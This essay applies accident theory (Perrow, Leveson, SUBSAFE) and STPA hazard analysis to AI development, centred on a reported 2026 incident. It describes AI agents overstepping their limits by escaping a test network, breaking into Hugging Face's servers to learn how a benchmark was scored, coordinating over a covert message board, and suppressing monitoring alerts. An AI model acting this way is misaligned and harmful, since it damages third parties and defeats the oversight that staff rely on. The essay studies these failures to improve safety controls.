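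Leveson and several colleagues object that both sides confuse reliability with safety. Perrow describes accidents that begin with failures, but the flaw that probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander did not require any part to fail. The safeguards he criticises are mostly backups, and their limits are little evidence about whether removing a hazard altogether would work. The Berkeley group make a similar mistake if they assume that an organisation that performs its tasks consistently must be safe, because it could also be following a dangerous procedure consistently. The objection is weaker against Perrow, because he counted faulty designs and procedures as failures.

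### SUBSAFE and the submarines lost

Leveson's example of a successful safety programme is SUBSAFE, which the US Navy created after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board. The exact cause is unknown, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the pressure of the sea. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them, on condition that this did not delay the ship, and found 14 percent below standard. At that rate, more than 400 joints may have been substandard. At least one probably burst, and salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

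SUBSAFE aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can surface if water gets in. Workers must produce signed records and test results for every component that matters to either aim, and the navy does not certify the submarine without them, however good the work was. One office sets the technical standards, a second manages cost and schedule, and a third runs the safety programme and audits the work. None of the three reports to another. Every year, staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing and are reminded that people were dying when it was recorded.

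*SUBSAFE*, a NASA briefing (Lloyd, 2006), lists 16 submarines that the US navy lost outside combat from 1915 to 1963, including Thresher. *USS Thresher* (2023), from NAVSEA, the naval command that runs the SUBSAFE safety programme, lists only one since then, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. This comparison makes SUBSAFE look somewhat more effective than it was, because 13 of the 16 earlier losses happened before 1945. But the navy still lost three submarines between 1945 and 1963, or one every six years, and at that rate it would have lost about ten more by 2023. Better submarines may account for part of the difference.

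Official accounts leave Scorpion out of SUBSAFE's record because, as Sullivan testified, it was not certified. Navy documents quoted in *Submiss* (Bradley, 1999), an article reprinted in the Congressional Record, explain why it had not been certified. In September 1967 the head of the navy wrote to a congressman that urgent operations sometimes forced the navy to postpone part of the safety work. The navy gave the affected submarines a minimum package of work and limited them to a shallower depth. In a confidential memorandum of April 1968, the month before Scorpion sank, the navy did not expect to certify it fully until 1974. SUBSAFE therefore applied to Scorpion, but the navy had put off much of the work to keep the submarine at sea. The claim that no certified submarine has been lost is correct, but it leaves out a failure by the organisation responsible for certifying them.

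Sullivan also said that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of Scorpion, and the navy's court of inquiry decided that the missing safety work played no part. Bradley disagrees, noting that Scorpion had no working system for emptying its ballast tanks in an emergency. NAVSEA itself gives the cause as unknown, so neither side can be sure.

Reviews of SUBSAFE in the mid-1980s found that people had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. The navy had already given the safety office more independence, and the loss of Challenger in 1986 added urgency to the reviews. SUBSAFE's record is good evidence that an organisation can keep one kind of accident very rare in a complex, tightly coupled system for decades, provided it keeps checking itself.

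### Where AI development falls

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018) and warned that AI systems are prone to such accidents. Kroll and colleagues, more cautiously, agree with Perrow that a system can fail as part of its normal behaviour, but reject the idea that great disasters are freak results of unforeseeable interactions, because people usually knew about the hazards beforehand.

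AI models are complex in Perrow's sense at every stage of development, since their developers cannot fully predict or explain what the models do. Kroll and colleagues argue that using one large model in place of many separate programs does not remove this complexity, because the model combines a vast number of components, inputs and human choices in a single part. Coupling varies much more from stage to stage.

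Training is loosely coupled as long as the model has no contact with the outside world, because staff can pause a run, go back to a saved copy and try again. Staff could have paused the OpenAI run with the flipped reward sign, but nobody was there overnight to do it. Idle computers are expensive, which gives a company a reason not to pause. Coupling becomes tighter when agents train with working tools and a network connection.

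A test on a closed network is also loosely coupled, because staff can stop and repeat it. If the network has an open route to the internet, stopping the test does not undo what an agent has already done to other people's computers. Barkett and colleagues note that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face reached systems in live use.

Internal use is probably the most complex stage. Agents that write training code create a feedback loop between one model and the next, which Perrow counts as a sign of complexity. How tightly coupled the system is depends on the company. Requiring a person to approve each important change leaves time to catch mistakes, whereas an error can spread at machine speed if agents can make changes on their own.

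After a model is released, a failure at one customer need not affect the others. Perrow saw something similar in the date-change failures of 1 January 2000, which hit many computers but stayed isolated. But customers using the same model share its flaws, so a single weakness could cause trouble for all of them at once. The company has some slack if the model runs on its own servers, but none once people have downloaded it.

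AI development thus comes closest to Perrow's most dangerous category when agents have a network connection or can change important code without approval. The company largely decides whether to allow either. Perrow wrote that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become less so. Air traffic control, for instance, became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in separate, narrow routes. Closed test networks, required approvals and gradual releases would do the same for AI, but would slow development somewhat.

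### Conditions that AI companies lack

High-reliability organisations tend to have stable technology, long experience and some protection from competition. An aircraft carrier's crew repeats the same few operations thousands of times and quickly finds out when something goes wrong. Sullivan described a submarine force with uniform training, a single type of product and more than 100,000 people who had been to sea. AI companies, by contrast, replace their main product within months. Barkett and colleagues point out that none of the frontier companies is much more than a decade old, and compare their competition to wartime. An engineer who stops a release may lose the company its lead over a rival, a larger consequence than the delay to one aircraft when a sailor stops a landing.

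The navy did not always have these advantages either. It faced no commercial competitor, but it postponed Scorpion's safety work under pressure from the Cold War and Vietnam. Thresher was also new technology, the first submarine of its class, yet the navy set up SUBSAFE within two months of losing it. A limited aim probably made this easier, since the programme covered flooding and recovery and left fires, weapons and reactors to others. An AI company cannot certify everything a model might do, but it could choose the few barriers that must hold, such as the isolation of a test network and the means to shut agents down, and require evidence that they will hold before every run.

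## What went wrong inside OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its new models could break into computers, and it relied on the test network being isolated. Agents that should have worked separately and offline found ways to communicate with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, largely to get better scores. The break-in affected 41 of Hugging Face's servers and four private collections of its code. It was an accident even though OpenAI's own customers lost nothing, because it was unintended and harmed another company.

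Most public knowledge of the weeks before the break-in comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and a shorter companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both published on 26 August 2026. According to these documents, the hazard, an open route from OpenAI's research network to the internet, existed by 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in began on 11 July. Staff noticed signs of trouble at least three times in those weeks.

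### What staff saw and decided

| Date (2026) | Signal | Who knew | Decision | What did not get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents were going online without permission | An internal team | Not public | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network | Responders, who traced it to a hacking test and to the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required | The same leaders did not learn what the responders had found about the message board |
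| 4–6 July | A shared internal service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Responders and the leaders responsible for incident response | They took the service offline, closed the known weakness and rebuilt it | The leaders did not realise that agents in separate runs had been communicating |
| 7 July | No new signal | Not public | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | The observations from May and June had not changed the leaders' view of the problem |
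| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI, as one of Hugging Face's customers | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the break-in with its agents |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders, then senior executives | They stopped the test, found the connection and told Hugging Face | OpenAI could not warn Hugging Face during the break-in, because it did not know about it |
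| 21 July | No new signal | The public | OpenAI disclosed its agents' role | OpenAI's account of the missed warnings followed on 26 August |

The gap between 27 June and 5 July is the hardest to explain. Incident responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it on 5 July. It is unclear whether the team that noticed the message board in May told anyone in security, or whether the staff on call in June had heard about that earlier observation.

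It is also unclear why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, and who accepted their advice. A test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so staff could plausibly have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. If so, the alert needed a reviewer who could tell an attack on the practice targets from an attack on the network around them.

OpenAI treated the July outage as a software fault and, by that standard, handled it competently. Responders revoked the agents' access, closed the weakness and told the software's maker about it the next day. But during the weeks when the message board and internet access existed, OpenAI had trained the model that later did most of the damage. Rebuilding the service did not change what that model had learned, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

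The alert on 19 July was partly good luck. It concerned an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders then found that credentials in the agents' files matched some that Hugging Face had replaced after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, so they might soon have made the connection themselves.

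OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of the early warning signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the companion post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". There the company also named weak escalation as one of the causes of the incident.

### The conditions of the test

OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. That is a good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking requests, but a weaker one for removing other safeguards, such as standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its customer setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The reviewing model would also have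 flagged many of the dangerous actions. These experiments do not show how well a test with such safeguards would measure hacking ability.

Monitoring did not cover these tests either, even though the models had the fewest restrictions in them. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and they covered most of the coding that agents did inside the company and many training runs.

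OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring system it was using by August would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, after the incident. For its investigation, it had improved its monitoring to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the system may have done better on this incident than it would on an unfamiliar one.

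A page would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test. On 27 June staff received an alert and let the test run. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. Monitoring is also weaker if agents can interfere with it. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the lawsuit's claim that in October OpenAI found and reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

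The choice of tasks made trouble more likely. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The unsolved tasks may simply be hard, though the people who built the test had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI also let the agents reason for much longer than it allows for customers, and it found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to use the message board.

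Including very hard tasks was reasonable in itself, because testing the limits of an ability requires some tasks beyond it. But the agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. It could have set the unsolved tasks aside until models had this training, but then it would not have known whether a new model could do them.

### Where the theories fit

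Turner's account of scattered warnings fits this record well. Signs accumulated among different people for six weeks, and nobody with authority put them together. OpenAI concludes that the behaviour of agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and Hopkins gives this kind of mismatch as one reason warnings are missed. On 5 July, however, responders recognised a security breach and applied the usual remedy. Turner had noticed that a smaller problem can distract people from a bigger one, as the broken service seems to have done here.

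The evidence for normalisation of deviance is weaker. The advice of 27 June looks like a first step, since staff identified an anomaly, judged it tolerable and carried on. But Vaughan described a series of such judgements, each based on the last, and OpenAI has documented only one. When the service failed a week later, staff took the failure seriously and shut the service down. They restarted the tests after a repair, so their confidence may have come from the repair rather than from a run of earlier successes. OpenAI's documents therefore give only limited support to Barkett and colleagues' reading of the incident as false assurance.

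Rasmussen's idea of drift fits in one respect. OpenAI describes its network controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time, and a company can gradually lose its safety margin through such trade-offs. But OpenAI's documents do not establish that deadlines or costs influenced the decisions of June and July, so drift is only a possible explanation.

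At OpenAI, the edge where accidents happen may have moved towards the organisation, because each new model was better at finding weaknesses than the last. Rasmussen's picture, in which the organisation moves towards the edge, does not capture this well. A network that was safe enough for one model could become unsafe for the next without anyone changing it, so a company in that position has to check its barriers again for every new model.

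Perrow's theory explains the technical side of the incident better than the human side. OpenAI attributes the breach to a combination of unexpected cooperation between agents, previously unknown software flaws, and indirect connections to the internet. Perrow calls this kind of interaction "interactive complexity". The link between training and testing added to it, because agents carried habits from one into the other.

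The system was not tightly coupled, though, until late in the incident. Staff had weeks to stop the tests and investigate what they had seen. The attack on Hugging Face lasted more than two days, and stopping the test during that time would have limited the damage. By 19 July there was much less slack. Responders began to shut the test down about five and a half hours after the first alert, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems spread during those hours. Perrow considered the Challenger disaster avoidable, and by the same reasoning he would probably have considered this incident avoidable too.

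The caution about hindsight that he raised over the Davis-Besse report still applies. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge how clear the 27 June alert was without knowing how many similar alerts staff handled that month.

OpenAI and the state of California now have the same disagreement about foresight. OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Both can be partly right. Hardly anyone could have predicted the exact route the agents took, but staff had seen agents on the internet without permission and could have treated that as a hazard without predicting the route.

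### What the investigations have left out

Two outside organisations also investigated: METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, with the agents' reasoning, and spoke to OpenAI staff. They were investigating the models' behaviour, and the restart on 7 July is the only decision in the table that falls within that week. They were not asked to examine the observation in May, the advice of 27 June, the repair or the late detection.

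METR and Redwood's work shows why a wider inquiry would be useful. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers to the test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's companion post also describes the agents' attention to scoring, but anyone who read only the technical report would have got a simpler and less accurate explanation. Outsiders with access to the records from May and June might also correct the account of those weeks.

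The public depends on OpenAI for the rest of the story. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026), the company promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The security firm CrowdStrike checked important findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI's lawyers, so part of its work may be confidential. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. Forlini adds that the report leaves out the instructions staff gave the agents.

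Mowshowitz's objection is the more serious one for understanding why OpenAI failed. We know a great deal about the night before the Challenger launch because a presidential commission questioned the engineers and managers who took part. We have no comparable record of what OpenAI's staff thought on 27 June, whether anyone argued for stopping the test, or who approved the restart on 7 July.

OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and it appears not to have published the results by the end of November 2026. Its spokesperson mentioned "a broader review of model activity" in October, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. That phrase suggests a search for other misbehaviour by agents, which would not answer questions about employees' decisions.

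Several official inquiries have begun. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In September, members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with questions about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. California subpoenaed the company around the start of October and sued it on 16 November.

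California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and says it was one of 80 known incidents (quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI itself told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these are not 80 confirmed attacks. A company that had often lost control of its agents would have had more reason to act on the next warning, so it would be worth finding out how many of the 80 incidents came before July and how many of those OpenAI knew about at the time.

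The complaint also differs from OpenAI's account of how the company discovered the problem. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alert came first and its staff then contacted Hugging Face. The difference affects whether OpenAI's monitoring caught the problem late or missed it entirely. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

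OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Altman has called the incident a complete error but rejects the state's description of it. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that at the same public event in November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said models had become so capable that companies had to think about safety and security, and that this was new and a big cultural change. This fits Bonta's claim that safety had carried too little weight before, but Brockman was speaking of the whole industry, and a comment made four months later is weak evidence of how people worked in June.

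If the case goes ahead, the state could obtain internal messages and question employees under oath, which might explain the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. But a lawsuit is meant to establish liability, which makes it an awkward way to learn about an accident. Employees who expect their messages to appear in court may write down fewer of their doubts, leaving less evidence for the next investigation.

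## How can a company find hazards before they cause an accident?

According to OpenAI, the first sign of an open route to the internet was that agents were already using it. Engineers have several methods of looking for such hazards in advance. In the USENIX article *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) point out that every such method has a model of the system, a theory of how problems occur, and a procedure for searching the model. The theory matters most because an analyst who believes that accidents start with broken parts will look for parts that could break.

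### Going through the parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists the parts of a system and works out how each could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, trace its use back to military technology in the 1940s and to the Apollo programme. The analyst usually gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe it is, how likely it is and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies them to get a priority. One row for an AI company's training network might look like this, with invented scores:

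| Part | Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert service that pages an engineer when an agent contacts an outside computer | It sends no page | Its message queue is full | The agent stays connected and nobody knows | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |

The company would deal with the highest priorities first. The scores are crude, since a minor fault that happens often (severity 3, likelihood 9) would also score 189 if it were equally hard to detect. But the row is useful because anyone who reads it will want to test the alert service regularly.

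Chemical engineers developed hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) for process plants, where the danger often lies in a flow or a temperature. A team goes through the design section by section and combines each such quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". For every combination that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences, existing safeguards and further action. On a training network, "more" combined with "outgoing traffic" would mean that agents reach computers they do not need. One possible cause is that someone widened the agents' permissions for an earlier experiment and never narrowed them, and the action would then be to check permissions before each run.

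Suppose instead that the alert service works, but the engineer reads the page and lets the run continue because the agents are supposed to be practising break-ins. No part has failed, so the FMEA has no row for this. Listing the engineer as a part and "wrong decision" as a failure would not explain why a competent person made that decision. A HAZOP team might do better, because it looks for any departure from the intended design. But it can miss faults in the design itself, for instance if nobody arranged for a team that notices odd behaviour to tell the engineer on call.

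Rismani and colleagues find a similar gap in AI developers' tools, which don't cover the connections between components and interactions. Some examine a single component, such as a dataset, and others examine one kind of interaction, such as how far a decision-maker relies on an AI assistant.

### Safety as a control problem

In the early 2000s Leveson proposed a different theory of accidents, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). It holds that accidents happen because the people and machines that should keep a system out of dangerous states do not control it well enough. The causes still include broken parts, which *Intro to Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Thomas, 2024) lists alongside unsafe interactions between parts, design errors, flawed requirements and the complex behaviour of people and software.

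Dobbe explains that control can take the form of a physical barrier, a company rule, a regulation or a habit of reporting problems. A controller may be a person, a team or a program. It needs a goal, a way to act on the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and a model of how the process works. Falzone and Treynor Sloss take these four conditions from W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics. Leveson calls the last one the process model, which for a human controller is what the person believes about the situation. She argues that accidents often happen when the process model does not match reality.

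Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate this with an outage at Google in 2021. Google sets quotas of computing resources for some of its internal services, and a program reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a much smaller quota. Google's system delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anyone. When the change took effect, the service ran short of resources and a significant outage followed.

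The program worked as its designers intended. Engineers had paid close attention to how it calculated quotas and much less to the information it received. The people who could have stopped the change could not see it. Google's system was therefore in a hazardous state for weeks, long enough to prevent the outage if anyone had been looking for that state.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and John Thomas, an MIT engineer, turned the theory into a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and published a handbook for it in 2018. The analysis has four steps.

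1. The analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it, so that "agents have an open route to the internet" becomes "agents must not have an open route to the internet".
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Arrows pointing down stand for control actions, such as commands, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback.
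3. They go through every control action and work out when it would be unsafe. There are four types: a controller does not give a necessary action, gives a wrong one, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or applies it for too long.
4. They develop scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could come about, and write safety requirements to prevent them.

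An action is usually unsafe only in certain circumstances, so analysts have to record those circumstances too. "The engineer does not halt the run" is not a useful finding by itself, because usually the engineer should not halt it. In the third step, analysts also ignore any existing safeguards, since they might otherwise skip a dangerous action on the assumption that a safeguard would catch it.

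### A worked example: halting and restarting a training run

The method works on organisations as well as machines. At an MIT workshop in March 2026, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus had participants draw the work of Google's on-call engineers as a control structure (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026). The following invented example does the same for a decision at an AI company.

The company is training a model by letting agents practise computer tasks, including break-ins, on a closed network. An alert indicates that an agent has contacted an outside computer. Someone must decide whether to halt the run, and later someone must decide whether to restart it.

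The company wants to prevent two losses: damage to other people's computers, and the release of a model with dangerous habits. It identifies two hazards. In the first (H1), agents run with an open route to outside computers. In the second (H2), training continues from a version of the model that was rewarded for leaving the network.

The controlled process is the training run, with its agents and network. It has four controllers:

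| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | What the controller must have right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | Sets the rules for halting and closes investigations | Incident reports | Whether the rules still suit the newest model |
| Training lead | Starts and restarts the run | Progress figures and repair reports | Whether the network is closed and the saved model is sound |
| On-call engineer | Halts the run and lifts the halt | Alerts and activity logs | Whether an agent is attacking a practice target or a real computer |
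| Control program | Starts and stops the agents' machines | Status messages from those machines | Which machines belong to the run |

The table already reveals two weaknesses. The on-call engineer receives nothing from other teams that may have seen similar behaviour, and the head of safety learns about the run only from reports that other people choose to write. The third and fourth steps then produce a list like this:

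| Type | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The engineer does not halt the run after an alert, while the route is open (H1) | The agents are practising break-ins, so the alert looks normal | The engineer must halt the run unless there is proof within 15 minutes that the alert is false |
| Given wrongly | The training lead restarts the run from a copy of the model saved after agents first left the network (H2) | The repair report covers only the network, and nobody has the job of checking the model | The lead must use an earlier copy unless the safety team has examined the later one |
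| Out of order | The lead restarts the run before anyone has confirmed that the route is closed (H1) | The network is working again, and the lead takes this as proof of the repair | Someone who did not make the repair must test the route, and the control program must block a restart until then |
| Too late | The engineer halts the run hours after the alert (H1) | The engineer needs the lead's approval, and the lead is asleep | The engineer must be able to halt the run alone |
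| Stopped too soon | The engineer lifts the halt because the alerts have ceased (H1) | The alerts ceased only because the run did | The halt must last until the head of safety closes the investigation |

Each unsafe control action can have several causes, and Google's engineers look for them in four places. For the first row, they would start with the engineer's decision, which may follow a company rule that allows a halt only after a confirmed breach. Next they would look at the feedback, since the alert may leave out that another team saw the same thing a month earlier. The other two places matter when the engineer does order a halt. The command may never reach the control program, or the program may stop only some of the agents' machines. An FMEA would probably find the last two causes, which are equipment failures, but it could easily miss the first two.

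The requirements have drawbacks. If most alerts are false, the first requirement will waste a lot of training time and staff will look for ways round it, so the company also needs more accurate alerts. Blocking restarts is a new control action, so the analysts have to check it against the same four types. For example, the program could keep blocking a restart long after the route is closed, until someone gets into the habit of overriding it. Perrow's warning that safeguards add new ways to fail applies here too, though analysts can use STPA to look for them.

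Several rows resemble decisions that OpenAI's staff faced in June and July 2026. Such rows are much easier to write after an accident than before one, so the example shows how the method works but is not evidence that it would have prevented the break-in.

### Trials on AI systems

A better test is an analysis completed before the incident. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, studied an imaginary AI company that lets an agent do some of its research. The agent can change code and browse the web, and staff do not know whether they can trust it. He took the scenario from a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. He focused on one loss, that of the company's intellectual property, and one hazard, that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company.

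His control structure includes the team that runs the safeguards, a human auditor, and other AI models that monitor the agent. He chose four unsafe control actions from a longer list and developed a scenario for each. In one, the team detects an attempt to send out data but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish urgent research. The team believes it can safely complete the task under closer monitoring, and security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. In another, the agent persuades the auditor to approve malicious work. This can happen only if the auditor can be persuaded and the agent has a channel for doing so, so someone who studied only the software or only the auditor could miss it.

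Mylius published this ten months before the break-in at Hugging Face. One of his 18 hazards was an agent creating unauthorised communication channels, which is what OpenAI's agents did with their message board. He deserves some credit, although a long list is likely to include something that later happens.

The study is weaker as a test of STPA against other methods. Mylius found causes that the original safety case sketch had left out, but that sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. No second team analysed the same system with another method, and he does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. He recommends that AI companies try STPA on a real system, with one or two people working on a single threat, and compare the results with those of their current methods. According to Mylius, the companies' safety frameworks in September 2025 mentioned workshops, internal discussions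 and expert forecasts but described no systematic way of identifying hazards.

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to real systems, though not frontier ones. They studied a Dutch program that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They had one preliminary meeting with the developers of the sepsis program and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin system, the lead author met monthly with two researchers for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

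They concluded that all four steps work for AI but need adapting, and wrote a guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), that explains how. The adaptations depend on the type of AI. Analysts can inspect a simple statistical formula, whereas a large generative model is opaque and can produce an enormous range of outputs. People also disagree about which of its outputs are harmful, while everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash. Rismani and colleagues report that the method let analysts trace a harm to the people able to prevent it and detect hazards that build up from several small problems. These are the researchers' reflections on their own analyses, so they are stronger evidence that the method is usable than that it is better than the alternatives.

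*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses Leveson's theory to organise the ways in which people could lose control of the most capable AI systems. It is intended as a guide for safety staff to causes they might overlook, and could make the fourth step less dependent on an analyst's imagination.

There is some sign of government interest too. An essay from around 2026 that shares the title of Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, describes risk modelling for loss of control. Its author writes that he did some of this work at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024. The essay borrows a principle from system safety, that disasters never have a single root cause. But his account is a personal recollection, not a publication by the institute, so it is weak evidence of how much the institute has used Leveson's methods.

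### The Google pilot and what followed

Mylius's main evidence that STPA is worth the effort comes from Google, where two engineers applied it part-time for five months and found defects. *STPA at Google* (2021), by Tim Falzone and John Thomas, says that doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Mylius quotes this sentence twice, the second time with "4 other major incidents", which may mean that the engineers had started from an incident they already knew about.

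This is encouraging, but there are reasons for caution. Falzone later co-wrote Google's article recommending the method, and Thomas co-wrote the handbook, so neither was a neutral judge. The incidents had also already happened, and causes are easier to find when people know what went wrong. The pilot dealt only with keeping services running, where a typical loss is an outage.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not repeat the figure in their 2024 article. They report that Google's engineers have since found hundreds of dangerous scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems and dealt with them before they caused an outage, and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks. They do not say how many of these scenarios would otherwise have led to an outage.

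Google has found it harder to spread the method among its staff. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus, a technical writer at the company, describes training that began in 2021 with a class of 40. Examples such as the Mars Polar Lander did not convince software engineers, who could not see how such cases applied to their own work. A two-day workshop on control structures was too short to teach people how much detail to include. Google then offered a three-day workshop on the whole method, which filled up within days, but only about half of those who registered came. Most who attended never tried STPA on their own systems.

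Holthaus also gives the best evidence that simple diagrams can help. A typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, but one with only four showed the engineers that a program lacked information it needed for its decisions. Many engineers told him that thinking about feedback had changed how they designed systems. A company might therefore benefit from the second step alone, even if few of its staff complete a full analysis.

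### What a finished analysis is worth

The quality of an STPA depends heavily on who does it. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded analysis of a highly consequential information system. The analysis had disappointed its sponsor even though the team was very talented. Two groups of analysts may also draw the same organisation differently, and a group that leaves a controller out of its diagram cannot find that controller's unsafe actions.

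Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best available basis when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. STPA also links each requirement to a hazard and a loss, so a reviewer can check the reasoning, which is hard to do with workshop notes. The method now has a standard, SAE J3307, and Thomas and Young discuss its use in such audits. These are good reasons to prefer a structured analysis to an unstructured one, but a structured analysis can still be incomplete. Falzone and Treynor Sloss call the method comprehensive, which can be true only of the system as the analysts have modelled it.

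The number of results is a practical problem. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) applied the method to electric air taxis in British airspace and identified 317 unsafe control actions. The analysts worked out possible causes for only the 110 they considered most important. This still produced 432 requirements, which they reduced to 124 priorities. Fifty-six of these were gaps in existing aviation regulations, policies or procedures, which suggests that the work was worthwhile. An AI company that replaces its main model within months would have to revise such a list repeatedly.

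*STPA for program management* (2025) describes a smaller analysis, in which three people studied a programme of training materials on generative AI in about 50 hours of work over four months. Mylius suggests that a company could begin with the loss it fears most and reuse much of the diagram later. He also expects AI models to take over part of the work, since each step is small and leaves a record, but he cites other researchers' warning that AI-written safety arguments should be treated as experimental for now. A company that used a model to analyse the safeguards around that model or its successor would need to include this use in the diagram.

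A long, tidy analysis can also make managers think they have dealt with the danger. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations come to perform risk management as an end in itself, whether or not it reduces risk. STPA is open to this because its product is a document. In the worked example, writing that the on-call engineer must be able to halt the run alone would not make the company safer until the engineer had the means to do so and had used them in a drill. Mylius recommends keeping the analysis focused on action and feeding its results directly into the company's safeguards. That is sensible advice, but a company under pressure to release a model can ignore it and still produce an impressive document.

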